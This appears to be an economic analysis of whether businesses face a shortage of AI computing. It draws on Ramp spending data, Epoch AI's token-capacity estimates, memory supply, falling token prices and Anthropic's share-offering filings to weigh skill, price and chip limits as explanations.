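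In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, below their peak in the summer. The share from customer service and support teams rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which Kharazian thinks may reflect chatbots that answer customers. All the other departments together spent less in October than in June, unless total spending in these data grew by more than 14% over that period.

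The growth of AI in customer support fits a shortage of skill and a shortage of computing equally well. Santos and Hani argue that, in general, activities that need little of a scarce resource should grow fastest. A support chatbot needs little skill or computing. A firm can set up one system to answer thousands of customers without training every employee to use AI, and Kharazian expects support work to suit fast, cheap models, which need less computing.

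### How spending changes with experience

In his December update, Kharazian called it a myth that firms have limitless demand for AI. A typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year, but monthly growth slows to 6.8% by month eighteen.

The first of these rates multiplies spending by nearly 13 in twelve months. It is unlikely to last, because at that pace the median firm would spend more than the top 1% do today in about two and a half years. The later rate would still double a firm's spending in under eleven months. It can be so much higher than the growth rate of total spending because a typical firm is small, while the total depends mostly on the top 1%.

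It is hard to tell why growth slows. A firm may run out of tasks it knows how to give to AI, or of tasks worth paying AI to do. Falling prices also held down bills more in later months than in earlier ones for a firm that began paying in June 2025 and reached month eighteen in November 2026. Comparing firms in month eighteen with firms in month six during the same calendar month would help, since both would face the same prices and could buy the same models.

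Firms also spend a larger share of their AI budget on frontier models over time. These models account for 25.2% of a firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21. Kharazian cites this as evidence against the idea that spending has slowed because firms are switching to cheap models. He thinks price cuts on models of every quality explain the slowdown better. In September he gave more weight to company defaults that steer staff to cheaper models. Both findings can be true, since a large firm may restrain its heaviest users while newer customers are still discovering what the best models can do.

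### Two readings of the gap between firms

It is doubtful that the median firm can come to look like the top 1% in its AI spending, though Kharazian wrote that readers watch his figures to see whether it will. People who think computing is the limit can argue that the top firms have found out what frontier models are worth, that others will follow, and that demand will then far exceed what data centres can supply. But a building contractor, for example, has no AI product to resell and may employ no programmers. The median firm could more plausibly come to resemble the top 10%, but Ramp's averages don't show how many of those firms do work that a contractor also does.

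A shortage of computing is probably not what keeps a firm's AI spending at $16.32 per employee a month, because the firm could buy more seats immediately. If a shortage is limiting spending today, it is probably doing so at the small number of firms that account for most of the spending.

The contractor and the software company can buy the same models at the same list prices, so the 625-fold difference between them must come mainly from the buyers. The opposing side concludes that most firms lack the skill to use more, but this assumes that the two firms have work equally suited to AI. If engineering teams account for 72% of spending, a firm without engineers will spend much less than one full of them, however skilled its staff. In Ramp's September data, 79.9% of information firms paid for AI, against 33.0% of hotels and restaurants. JPMorganChase likewise found much higher adoption among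 small businesses in knowledge-intensive industries than in labour-intensive ones, though it also suggested that training might be needed to close the gaps.

The growth in a firm's first year is better evidence for the skill explanation. Spending rises nearly thirteenfold in those twelve months, while a firm's line of business rarely changes much, so the type of work cannot be the only thing that determines how much a firm spends. Learning is an obvious possible explanation for the growth, but the models also improved over the same period, and a firm that starts with a trial for a few employees will spend more when it buys seats for everyone else, even if nobody becomes more skilled.

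To tell whether some firms spend more on AI because they are better at using it or because their work suits it better, a researcher would have to compare firms that do nearly the same work. For example, two accountancy practices might each have 50 employees, a similar mix of jobs and clients, and access to the same models under the same limits. If one spends $15 per employee a month and the other $600, differences in their work are unlikely to explain the gap. But if nearly all such practices spend between $10 and $30, accountants and software companies probably spend different amounts because their work differs.

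Something close to the necessary data exists. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) combined payment records from Ramp with workforce records from Revelio Labs for more than 21,000 American firms to study how AI affects hiring. The same records could help researchers match firms by their workers' occupations as well as by industry and size. Researchers would also need to match firms by funding and by how long they have paid for AI, and to exclude those that resell tokens.

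A large gap in AI spending between matched firms would not prove that skill was the cause. One practice might keep its files on paper, have a partner who distrusts AI, or waste tokens. The researcher would need to see what happens when skill changes but the work doesn't, such as when a practice hires a manager from a firm that already uses AI heavily. If its AI spending then rises faster than at matched practices that made no such hire, and it gets more done for the money, a lack of skill had probably been limiting its spending.

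## Whether the world's chips can serve the tokens businesses want

Cloud executives can see their own waiting lists, but not the whole market. To show that the world is short of computing, or soon will be, someone has to compare the tokens its chips could produce with the tokens customers want. The argument has four premises:

1. It is possible to estimate how many tokens the world's chips can produce.
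2. It is possible to estimate how many tokens customers want at today's prices.
3. The number they want is growing faster than the number the chips can produce.
4. Customers want tokens that only large models can supply, so they won't settle for small models that need less computing.

Epoch AI worked through the first three in its May 2026 estimate. The designs of the leading closed models are secret, so it used Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It then calculated how many tokens that model could produce running on all of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumed they were all in racks of 72.

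### How a rack of chips serves a request

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which take up about 500 gigabytes. The chips hold the weights in memory and have to move them to the processor cores before the cores can use them in calculations. The time a request takes therefore depends on how fast the cores calculate and on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the cores. Epoch AI assumed that the slower of the two determines how long each stage of a request takes.

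The first stage, called prefill, processes the prompt. The chips work on all the input tokens in parallel, so they need to move the weights only once for the whole prompt. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, one type of Blackwell rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to move the data, however many users it is serving, and another millisecond of calculation for each user. With several hundred users, calculation takes nearly all the time. Prefill also fills the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the chips from processing the prompt again for every token of the answer.

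The second stage, decode, writes the answer. Memory bandwidth limits its speed, because the rack has to read the 500 gigabytes of weights again for each token, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 868 milliseconds, during which the cores are mostly idle.

Providers use batching, which means serving many users at once, so that one pass through the weights can produce a token for every user in the batch. By Epoch AI's simplified formulas, a rack with one user would produce about 1,150 tokens a second. With 100 users it would produce about 109,000, because each pass takes only 6% longer. Total output stops rising at about 870 users and 670,000 tokens a second, when the cores are as busy as the memory, and adding more users after that slows everyone down.

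To get this far, a provider must process the next batch of prompts while the cores would otherwise be idle during decode. Without that overlap, the batch of 870 would take two-thirds longer. Many providers probably also use a small "draft" model to guess several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass. Epoch AI estimated that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit.

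Real racks are slower than these formulas suggest. Epoch AI corrected for this using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis on 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same basic design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their advertised calculating speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimate for a rack from more than 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. That figure is still an extrapolation, because the busiest runs used far fewer than the 72 chips in a full rack.

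### What the Blackwell chips could produce

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three lengths of request. The last column adds the input tokens that the chips would process to produce that much output.

| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 156 billion |
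| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, but input and output combined fall by a factor of less than three. Most of the drop in output occurs because a long request has 16 times as much input for the same length of answer. The rest occurs because the chips must relate each token to all the text before it, which takes more calculation and a bigger cache when the text is longer.

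Epoch AI treated every request as new, but when an agent resends its history, the provider can reuse the cache from the previous step, so the last row is probably too low. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) reported that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models, and built a benchmark in which the cache already holds more than 95% of the input. Artificial Analysis, which also tests chips on agent work, found that agents' outputs are often only a few hundred tokens long. Caching removes most of the calculation but not the demands on memory. By Epoch AI's figures, one user's cache grows from about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens to 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000, and the chips have to read all of it for each new token.

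Epoch AI expected capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. The world's total calculating speed was growing at that rate, and its total memory bandwidth was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast capacity can grow.

### How many tokens customers want

Customers' current token use is the easiest part of demand to measure. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, many of them for the summaries in its search results. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated the world total at about 5 billion a second. If that total includes input tokens, as Google's very likely does, the Blackwell chips could process 13 times as many, even if every request were long.

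Usage doesn't measure unmet demand, however, because customers can't use tokens that nobody will sell them. Epoch AI therefore estimated how many tokens software engineers would use if they all used AI as heavily as those at Apple and Meta. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Including the accompanying input, that would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model at the time, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If a typical request had 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, that was about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

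The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI daily, which would be about 14 million engineers worldwide. If each of them used 1 million output tokens a day, together they would need about 200 million tokens a second. At 25 million a day each, they would need about 4 billion a second.

The upper figure overstates demand at today's prices. It comes from applying a spending cap for some engineers at one of the world's richest companies to all 14 million engineers, as if it were their normal spending. At $300 a day, they would spend more than $1 trillion over 250 working days, about six times Menlo Ventures' estimate of all enterprise spending on AI. The same budget spent on Opus would buy only about 800 million tokens a second.

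The figure based on Meta is more believable. Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.56 per million tokens in October. At that price, Meta's level of use would cost about $400 per employee a month, or $67 billion a year for all 14 million engineers. Businesses already spend more than that on AI. The estimate leaves out accountants, lawyers and other workers who might start using agents, so future demand could be much higher.

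### When demand would overtake supply

Google's traffic and Exponential View's total had both been growing about tenfold a year, so Epoch AI took that as the growth rate of demand. If demand (D) grows tenfold each year and supply (S) grows by a factor of 3.4, the ratio of supply to demand shrinks by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, each year. The number of years until demand catches up is

t = ln(S/D) / ln(10/3.4)

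For short requests, with supply of 20 billion and demand of 4 billion, this is ln(5)/ln(2.94), or about a year and a half. For long requests, with supply of 500 million and demand of 200 million, it is about ten months. The table gives the result for every combination.

| Supply (output tokens per second) | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (short requests) | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
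| 6 billion (medium requests) | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 500 million (long requests) | 10 months | Demand is already ahead |

The bottom row makes a shortage look closer than it is because it compares supply for long requests with demand calculated for medium ones. The total Meta's employees used, 60 trillion tokens, is fixed, so if a typical request had 128,000 tokens of input instead of 25,000, a much smaller share of that total would be output. Demand from all engineers would then be about 30 million output tokens a second instead of 200 million, and a supply of 500 million a second would last about two and a half years instead of ten months. When supply and demand are calculated for requests of the same length, a shortage at Meta's level of use is about two and a half to three and a half years away for all three lengths.

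The starting dates also differ, because the chip count is from the end of 2025 and the reports of heavy use are from the following spring. Five more months of supply growth would push each projected date back by nearly six months.

### Chips left out and chips used for other work

Blackwell chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing when Epoch AI made its estimate. Older Nvidia chips and other companies' chips supplied the rest. Including these would multiply supply by up to 2.5 and delay a shortage by about ten months. The supply of the chips left out is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of those shipped the quarter before.

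But AI companies also need chips to train models and run experiments. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) conservatively assumes that only 20% of computing would serve paying customers. If that share applied today, a supply estimate that included every chip, but only a fifth of its time, would be half of Epoch AI's figure, and a shortage would come about eight months sooner. This helps explain why cloud companies are turning customers away even though the world's traffic would fill less than a tenth of the Blackwell chips.

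Providers also need enough chips for the busiest hour, but Epoch AI spread engineers' daily use evenly over 24 hours. On the marketplace Zhu studied, a supply of chips just large enough for the busiest hour would be 69% busy on average. If demand for coding agents follows the same pattern, providers would start to run short of chips in the afternoons about four months before average demand caught up with supply.

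The same chips would also produce fewer tokens with a frontier model. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot sold close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much per token to run, and the Blackwell chips could produce only about a quarter as many of its tokens. That would bring a shortage more than a year closer. The guess about profits could easily be wrong, but the adjustment is in the right direction for frontier models.

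### How fast demand is growing

The dates depend mostly on the growth rates. Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, collected the public figures in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). In these figures, Google's traffic grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026, though over the last seven months of that period it grew at a rate of about 4.7 times a year. Tokens processed for Microsoft Foundry customers grew by about 30% a quarter, or 2.9 times a year. The next table repeats the calculation for short requests, with supply of 20 billion and demand of 4 billion. The last column uses the faster growth in supply that Epoch AI has since measured.

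| Yearly growth in demand | If supply grows 3.4 times a year | If supply grows 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 7 times | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 4.7 times | 5 years | About 75 years |
| 2.9 times | Never | Never |

The table shows that the calculation can settle little, because halving the growth rate of demand moves the date by years, and the published rates differ by more than a factor of two. A date 75 years away isn't credible anyway, and neither is the assumption that any of these rates will last even five years.

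Matsuoka thought even the slower rates overstated growth in demand. Companies tend to publish token counts when the numbers are impressive. Some of OpenRouter's growth comes from customers who used to buy directly from a model company, and some Chinese providers sell below cost. After allowing for these and other biases, he estimated that underlying demand was growing two- to threefold a year. He also thought that businesses had begun in the spring to use as few tokens as they could, and that earlier growth rates should be treated as upper limits until two quarters of new data were available.

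The data since then show no slowdown in token use. OpenRouter handled about 31 trillion tokens a week in late May, according to Matsuoka, and 164 trillion in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. Token volume on Ramp also kept rising, and it rose much faster than spending because the average price fell.

The fall in price matters because the second premise is about demand at today's prices. Ramp's 41% drop between March and September 2026 equals an annual fall of about 65%. Researchers' estimates of elasticity from OpenRouter range from about 0.7 to 1.1. At those values, a 65% price cut would by itself increase the number of tokens bought two to three times. If total volume grows tenfold in a year, it would have grown only about three to five times at a constant price, which is close to the growth in supply.

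This correction is rough because the price and volume figures cover different periods and customers, and because part of the fall in the average price came from switching to cheaper models. But switching also reduces the computing needed per token, so it too makes demand for computing grow more slowly than the number of tokens.

Token counts are another source of error because companies split text into tokens differently. The same document can be 10,000 tokens for one model and 13,000 for another. A provider that switched to a finer split would report more traffic without doing more work. Totals that combine companies' counts, like Exponential View's, therefore mix different units, though a single company's growth rate is reliable as long as it keeps counting the same way.

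### Whether only large models will do

Epoch AI held model size fixed, but customers want a task done well enough, and the models that can do it keep getting smaller. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's frontier models quickly, so everyday users could keep what they have now even if large models became expensive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

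Many customers are already moving to cheaper models. Matsuoka reports that models costing less than $1 per million input tokens handled 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 and 41% in June. If the rest of the market did the same, a shortage of tokens from Kimi-sized models might never affect people who use AI to write emails and summarise meetings.

Spending is distributed very differently from tokens. In late May, Anthropic took about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter with 11% of the tokens. Its best models cost $25 to $30 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, cost less than 20 cents. The businesses in Ramp's data also spend a growing share of their AI budgets on frontier models as they gain experience. The fourth premise is therefore false for most tokens but may well be true for most spending.

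The best models also keep improving. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, about the same as the best models of August 2025. By November 2026 the record was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Tasks that needed a frontier model when Epoch AI made its estimate may soon run on a much cheaper model, but the newest models make new tasks possible. A shortage of frontier tokens could therefore last for years, even if each task becomes cheap soon after a model can first do it.

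### Memory as the limit on new chips

Decode depends on memory bandwidth, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips placed next to the processor. Only three big companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In April 2026 all three said they had sold most of their supply for the year, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips, which come from the same factories, rose about 90% in the first quarter, and that memory makes up 40–50% of an AI chip's component cost. New factories won't add much supply until 2027 and 2028, and the head of SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

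Alderson, a technology blogger, argued in the spring that the supply of memory would limit the world's AI data centres to about 15 gigawatts of power until 2027. He estimated that only 1–2% of professional and managerial workers used agents and that providers were already struggling, so he doubted that they could cope if the share rose to 5%. His argument assumes that new users would need as many tokens as the first ones, most of whom were programmers. A lawyer who asks an agent to check one contract a day would need far fewer tokens than a programmer.

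Matsuoka's own scenarios give the most useful statement of what it would take to fill the chips. He assumed that announced building plans would multiply capacity by 2.6 by 2029, while better software and smaller models would cut the data moved per token by 30% a year. If the chips are fully busy in 2026 and the number of tokens grows by a factor of g each year, the share of capacity in use three years later is roughly

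(g × 0.7)³ / 2.6

If demand for tokens grew 1.5 times a year, customers would use only about 45% of the chips' capacity by 2029. At 2 times a year, supply and demand would roughly balance, and at 2.5 times, customers would want twice what the chips could produce. If efficiency improved by only 15% a year, supply and demand would balance at demand growth of 1.6 times a year. Matsuoka considers such a slowdown possible because methods for compressing the KV cache are close to their theoretical limit.

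These thresholds assume that capacity grows by only 2.6 times in three years, or less than 40% a year. On that assumption, the much higher growth rates in the trackers would suggest a severe shortage. If capacity instead grew by Epoch AI's factor of 3.4 each year, the number of tokens would have to grow nearly fivefold a year to keep the chips busy. Matsuoka therefore expects much slower growth than Epoch AI does, in both supply and demand.

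### Estimates from the autumn

Recent data on supply are closer to Epoch AI's estimate than to Matsuoka's. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) sets out an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Li combined the index with sales data and reported on November 18, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its calculating speed had grown only 2.6-fold. Although memory may be scarce, newer chips make much better use of it.

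Whether this pace can continue is less certain. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock of computing power will eventually slow to the same rate. For inference capacity to keep growing at even 3.4 times a year, chips' inference performance would then have to keep improving faster than their calculating speed.

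In October Li and Bye estimated how many agents the hardware made from 2025 to 2027 could run, assuming that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production. Agents based on the best current models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 1.9 billion agents could run at once. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

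At current prices, a fifth of that hardware could earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Customers would then be paying for between a fifth and two-fifths of the tokens on offer, unless prices fell, data centres opened late or AI companies kept more of the chips for themselves. Epoch AI warned of a shortage in its May estimate and raised the possibility of a glut in its October one. Both could be right, since shortages of memory and power can limit customers in 2026, before the chips on order for 2027 arrive.

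## What prices and rationing say about a shortage

If businesses want more tokens than data centres can produce, sellers can either raise the price until enough customers drop out or hold the price and ration tokens. Prices and quotas are easier to observe than the output of every chip in the world. Anthropic was rationing in spring 2026, but the average price that American businesses paid per token fell by about half between March and October, although some commentators had expected prices to rise.

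### Signs of a shortage in the spring

In April Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-fee plans to run OpenClaw, an agent tool from another developer, and moved that use to pay-as-you-go billing. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that customers of the company's own products and API would get priority (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*).

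This is good evidence that Anthropic was short of computing, but weaker evidence that businesses were. An extra token costs a subscriber nothing until they reach the plan's cap, so subscribers will use tokens that are worth far less to them than they cost to produce. A seller would want to prevent this even if it had spare chips. The customers Anthropic protected included those who pay by the token, as most of its business customers do.

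In May, Anthropic also agreed to rent capacity from a competitor, SpaceX, at two data centres built for SpaceX's AI unit, xAI. The price was $1.25 billion a month after a cheaper first two months, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid a rival that much if it could easily have found chips elsewhere. But Elon Musk said SpaceX didn't need all the capacity, so SpaceX had chips to spare while Anthropic was restricting its users.

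Anthropic's results for July to September give the best evidence on the price of renting chips. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). One would expect a large premium for immediate delivery if few chips were free now and many were on order. But this is only one buyer's experience, and booking late costs more in many markets that have no shortage.

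Cloud companies' unfilled orders are harder to interpret. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for capacity it never uses. If AWS counts all $110.0 billion in its $578 billion of signed contracts, Anthropic accounts for about 19% of their value. These orders reflect what Anthropic expects its customers to want over many years, so they don't show that those customers are failing to get tokens today.

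### The fall in token prices

The effective price on Ramp peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March, then fell to $0.68 in early September and $0.56 in the week ending October 23. On November 11, Kharazian reported that the price had fallen 21% over the previous month. The October figure probably already includes part of that fall.

List prices began to fall late in the summer. Kharazian had not yet seen broad price cuts by the American companies when Ramp published *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* in July. OpenAI then cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Roytburg reported that between August 1 and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to 48 cents and Anthropic's fell 22% to 90 cents.

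Those percentages imply prices of about 77 cents and $1.15 on August 1. If customers were then splitting their tokens equally between the two companies, the average price was about 96 cents. That would mean it fell by roughly 19 cents in the four months or so after the March peak, then by another 28 cents in under six weeks. Caching and cheaper models could account for the first drop, since sellers had not yet made broad price cuts. The second drop coincided with the cuts in list prices.

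OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern. From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on the marketplace rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84%. Much of the added volume came from agents, which repeatedly resend text that the provider has already cached. A new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, so a shift towards agents lowers the average price even if no seller cuts prices.

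OpenRouter also reports a separate price for customers whose requests look like they come from a person rather than an agent. That price fell from 82 cents per million tokens in early January to 41 cents in early November. Some of these customers may have moved to cheaper models, but growth in agents can't explain the drop.

A price that falls while volume rises is hard to reconcile with a worsening shortage. A seller that is already selling everything it can produce loses money by cutting its price, because it can't increase its sales to make up the difference.

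### What October's figures imply about demand

Kharazian's November figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. Spending rose 1.65% in October, and the price fell 21% over about the same time. Since the number of tokens is spending divided by price, it changed by a factor of

1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.287

Customers therefore bought about 29% more tokens. Dividing 29 by 21 would give an elasticity of 1.4, but with changes this large the answer depends on whether one measures the percentages from the old level or the new one. Logarithms avoid the problem:

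ln(1.287) / −ln(0.79) ≈ 1.07

A result close to one means only that spending barely moved while the price fell. It measures customers' response to the price if nothing else changed demand during the month. That is unlikely, because AI companies released new models and the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by a percentage point. The table shows how the estimate changes if demand would have grown anyway.

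| Growth in demand at unchanged prices | Extra growth due to the lower price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 1.07 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 7% | 0.30 |

Growth of 10% a month would triple demand in a year, the top of Matsuoka's range for underlying demand. The elasticity would then be about two-thirds, close to the lower of the two estimates from OpenRouter. Spending would have risen 10% at constant prices, so the price cuts would have offset most of a month's growth in spending.

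The price and the spending used in the calculation also cover different purchases. The 1.65% spending figure includes subscriptions and rented chips, whereas the price covers only tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference matters little here, because using the rise in token spending at either company instead (2.1% at OpenAI, 0.5% at Anthropic) gives an elasticity between 1.02 and 1.09.

The choice of dates affects the estimate more. Ramp found that volume rose 37.1% and spending rose 8.9% between a single week in September and one in October, which gives a price elasticity of demand of 1.37.

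A change in the kind of tokens customers buy can produce the same result without any price cut. Suppose a firm buys a million tokens for $1 and then, while prices stay the same, starts using an agent that adds a million cached tokens for 10 cents. Its token use doubles, its average price falls 45% and its spending rises 10%, so the formula gives an elasticity of 1.16.

These estimates are too rough to show whether a price cut raises spending slightly or lowers it. They suggest that if sellers had brought more chips into service in October and cut prices to keep them in use, they would have sold many more tokens but earned little more revenue. The supply of computing could still have limited how many tokens Ramp's customers bought that month, but it probably did not limit their spending.

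### Whether businesses want the best models

People who believe in a shortage usually say the shortage is of high-quality tokens. On Ramp, frontier models account for about half of tokens and over two-thirds of spending. Their share of tokens peaked at 53% in August and fell to 45% by early September, still above its level at the start of July. Their share of spending rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

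These shares can be used to estimate how much of the fall in the average price came from firms switching to cheaper models. If frontier models had 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending in September, their tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as other models' tokens. At an average of $0.68 per million tokens, frontier models cost about $1.02 and the rest about $0.40. At those prices, returning frontier models to their August share of 53% of tokens would raise the average to only $0.73.

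Trading down would then explain about 5 cents of the 28-cent fall in the average after August 1, or about 7 cents if scaled up to August's higher prices. The estimate misses switches within each group, such as from one frontier model to a cheaper one, but it still supports Kharazian's December conclusion that price cuts matter more than trading down.

Kharazian's finding that frontier models' share of a firm's AI spending rises to 64% by month 21 also contradicts the idea that businesses try the best models, find them unnecessary and settle for cheap ones. But any firm that had reached month 21 by late 2026 must have started by early 2025, so the data for later months come from early adopters, which may employ more programmers than firms starting now. In this analysis, he defined a frontier model as one priced above $15 per million output tokens, so a price cut can move a model out of the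 group even if firms use it just as before.

Developers on OpenRouter buy cheaper, less capable models. The investor Tunguz calculated in *model release exhaustion* that in one week of August the average token there went to a model about 77% as good as the best available. Customers paid an average of about $0.50 per million tokens, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about $20. OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they probably understate demand for frontier models.

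Demand for the newest models was also weaker than we would expect if there were a long queue for them. In August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that businesses had taken up Fable 5 more slowly than expected. Businesses spend most of their AI money on high-quality tokens, but that doesn't mean they want more than sellers can supply at today's price.

### How open models affect prices

Open models have a tiny share of the business market. Ramp estimated that at most 3.6% of businesses used them in August, and Kharazian put them at 1% of AI spending in December, a figure that excludes firms running the models themselves. He compared them to low-cost airlines, which limit what larger carriers can charge even on routes where they have few passengers.

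Suppose a job costs $5 on a closed model and $1 on an open one, and the customer thinks the closed model's better answer is worth an extra $2. The customer will switch unless the closed model's price drops to $3. If the seller cuts the price in time, it keeps the customer, and competition from the open model has caused a 40% price cut without any sales of the open model.

Kharazian predicted in July that American companies would respond to Chinese open models by cutting prices, and they did so within weeks. Competition among the American companies could also explain the cuts. SpaceX's AI business, for example, was selling to 6.3% of Ramp's customers by October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

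Cheap competitors can hold prices down only if they have the chips to serve customers who switch. On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, while the total number of tokens grew enormously, so plenty of computing was available for open models. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, so their tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average. The growth in open models doesn't rule out a shortage of closed models.

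### What Anthropic's share offering reveals

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, appeared on October 26. The filing reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 80% of it from customers who pay by usage. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown 144% from the first.

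Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between those two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that amount back would raise the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%, so most of the slowdown must have come from usage. However, the August price cuts affected only part of the quarter and would reduce revenue more over a full one.

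Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown mainly on competition. Customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, some objected to how Fable retains data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. All of these explanations involve weaker demand for Anthropic's services rather than limits on its ability to supply them.

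Yet in the same quarter Anthropic paid extra for $5.0 billion of short-term computing. It may have needed many of the chips for research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The split is uncertain, because Kahn also reported that Anthropic earns more than two dollars for each dollar of computing, and these figures give only about $1.35. But if the split is even roughly right, Anthropic could have been short of chips while its customers could buy all the tokens they wanted.

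Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments vary widely because the October filing left the total blank and reporters added up different contracts. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) used a September draft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the October filing. *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an AI-assisted article from The Culled Criterion, reached its total of about $637 billion by adding up the contracts with seven providers for which the filing gives dollar amounts. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

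The difference probably comes from leases. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Adding these to the $475 billion of cloud purchases that Kahn counted gives $796 billion, although Mowshowitz may have reached his figure another way. Anthropic has since published its own total, which rose to $900.9 billion in an amendment of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

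| Source of the figure | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Almazora, September draft | $518 billion | Computing |
| Forlini, October filing | Up to $567 billion | Computing |
| The Culled Criterion, October filing | $637 billion | $431 billion of minimum payments and rent, plus $206 billion that is payable on delivery or is only an upper limit |
| Kahn, October filing | $475 billion to $750 billion | Cloud purchases alone, then with chip leases |
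| Mowshowitz, October filing | About $800 billion | Probably cloud purchases and leases not yet started |
| Anthropic, November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases |
| Anthropic, November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

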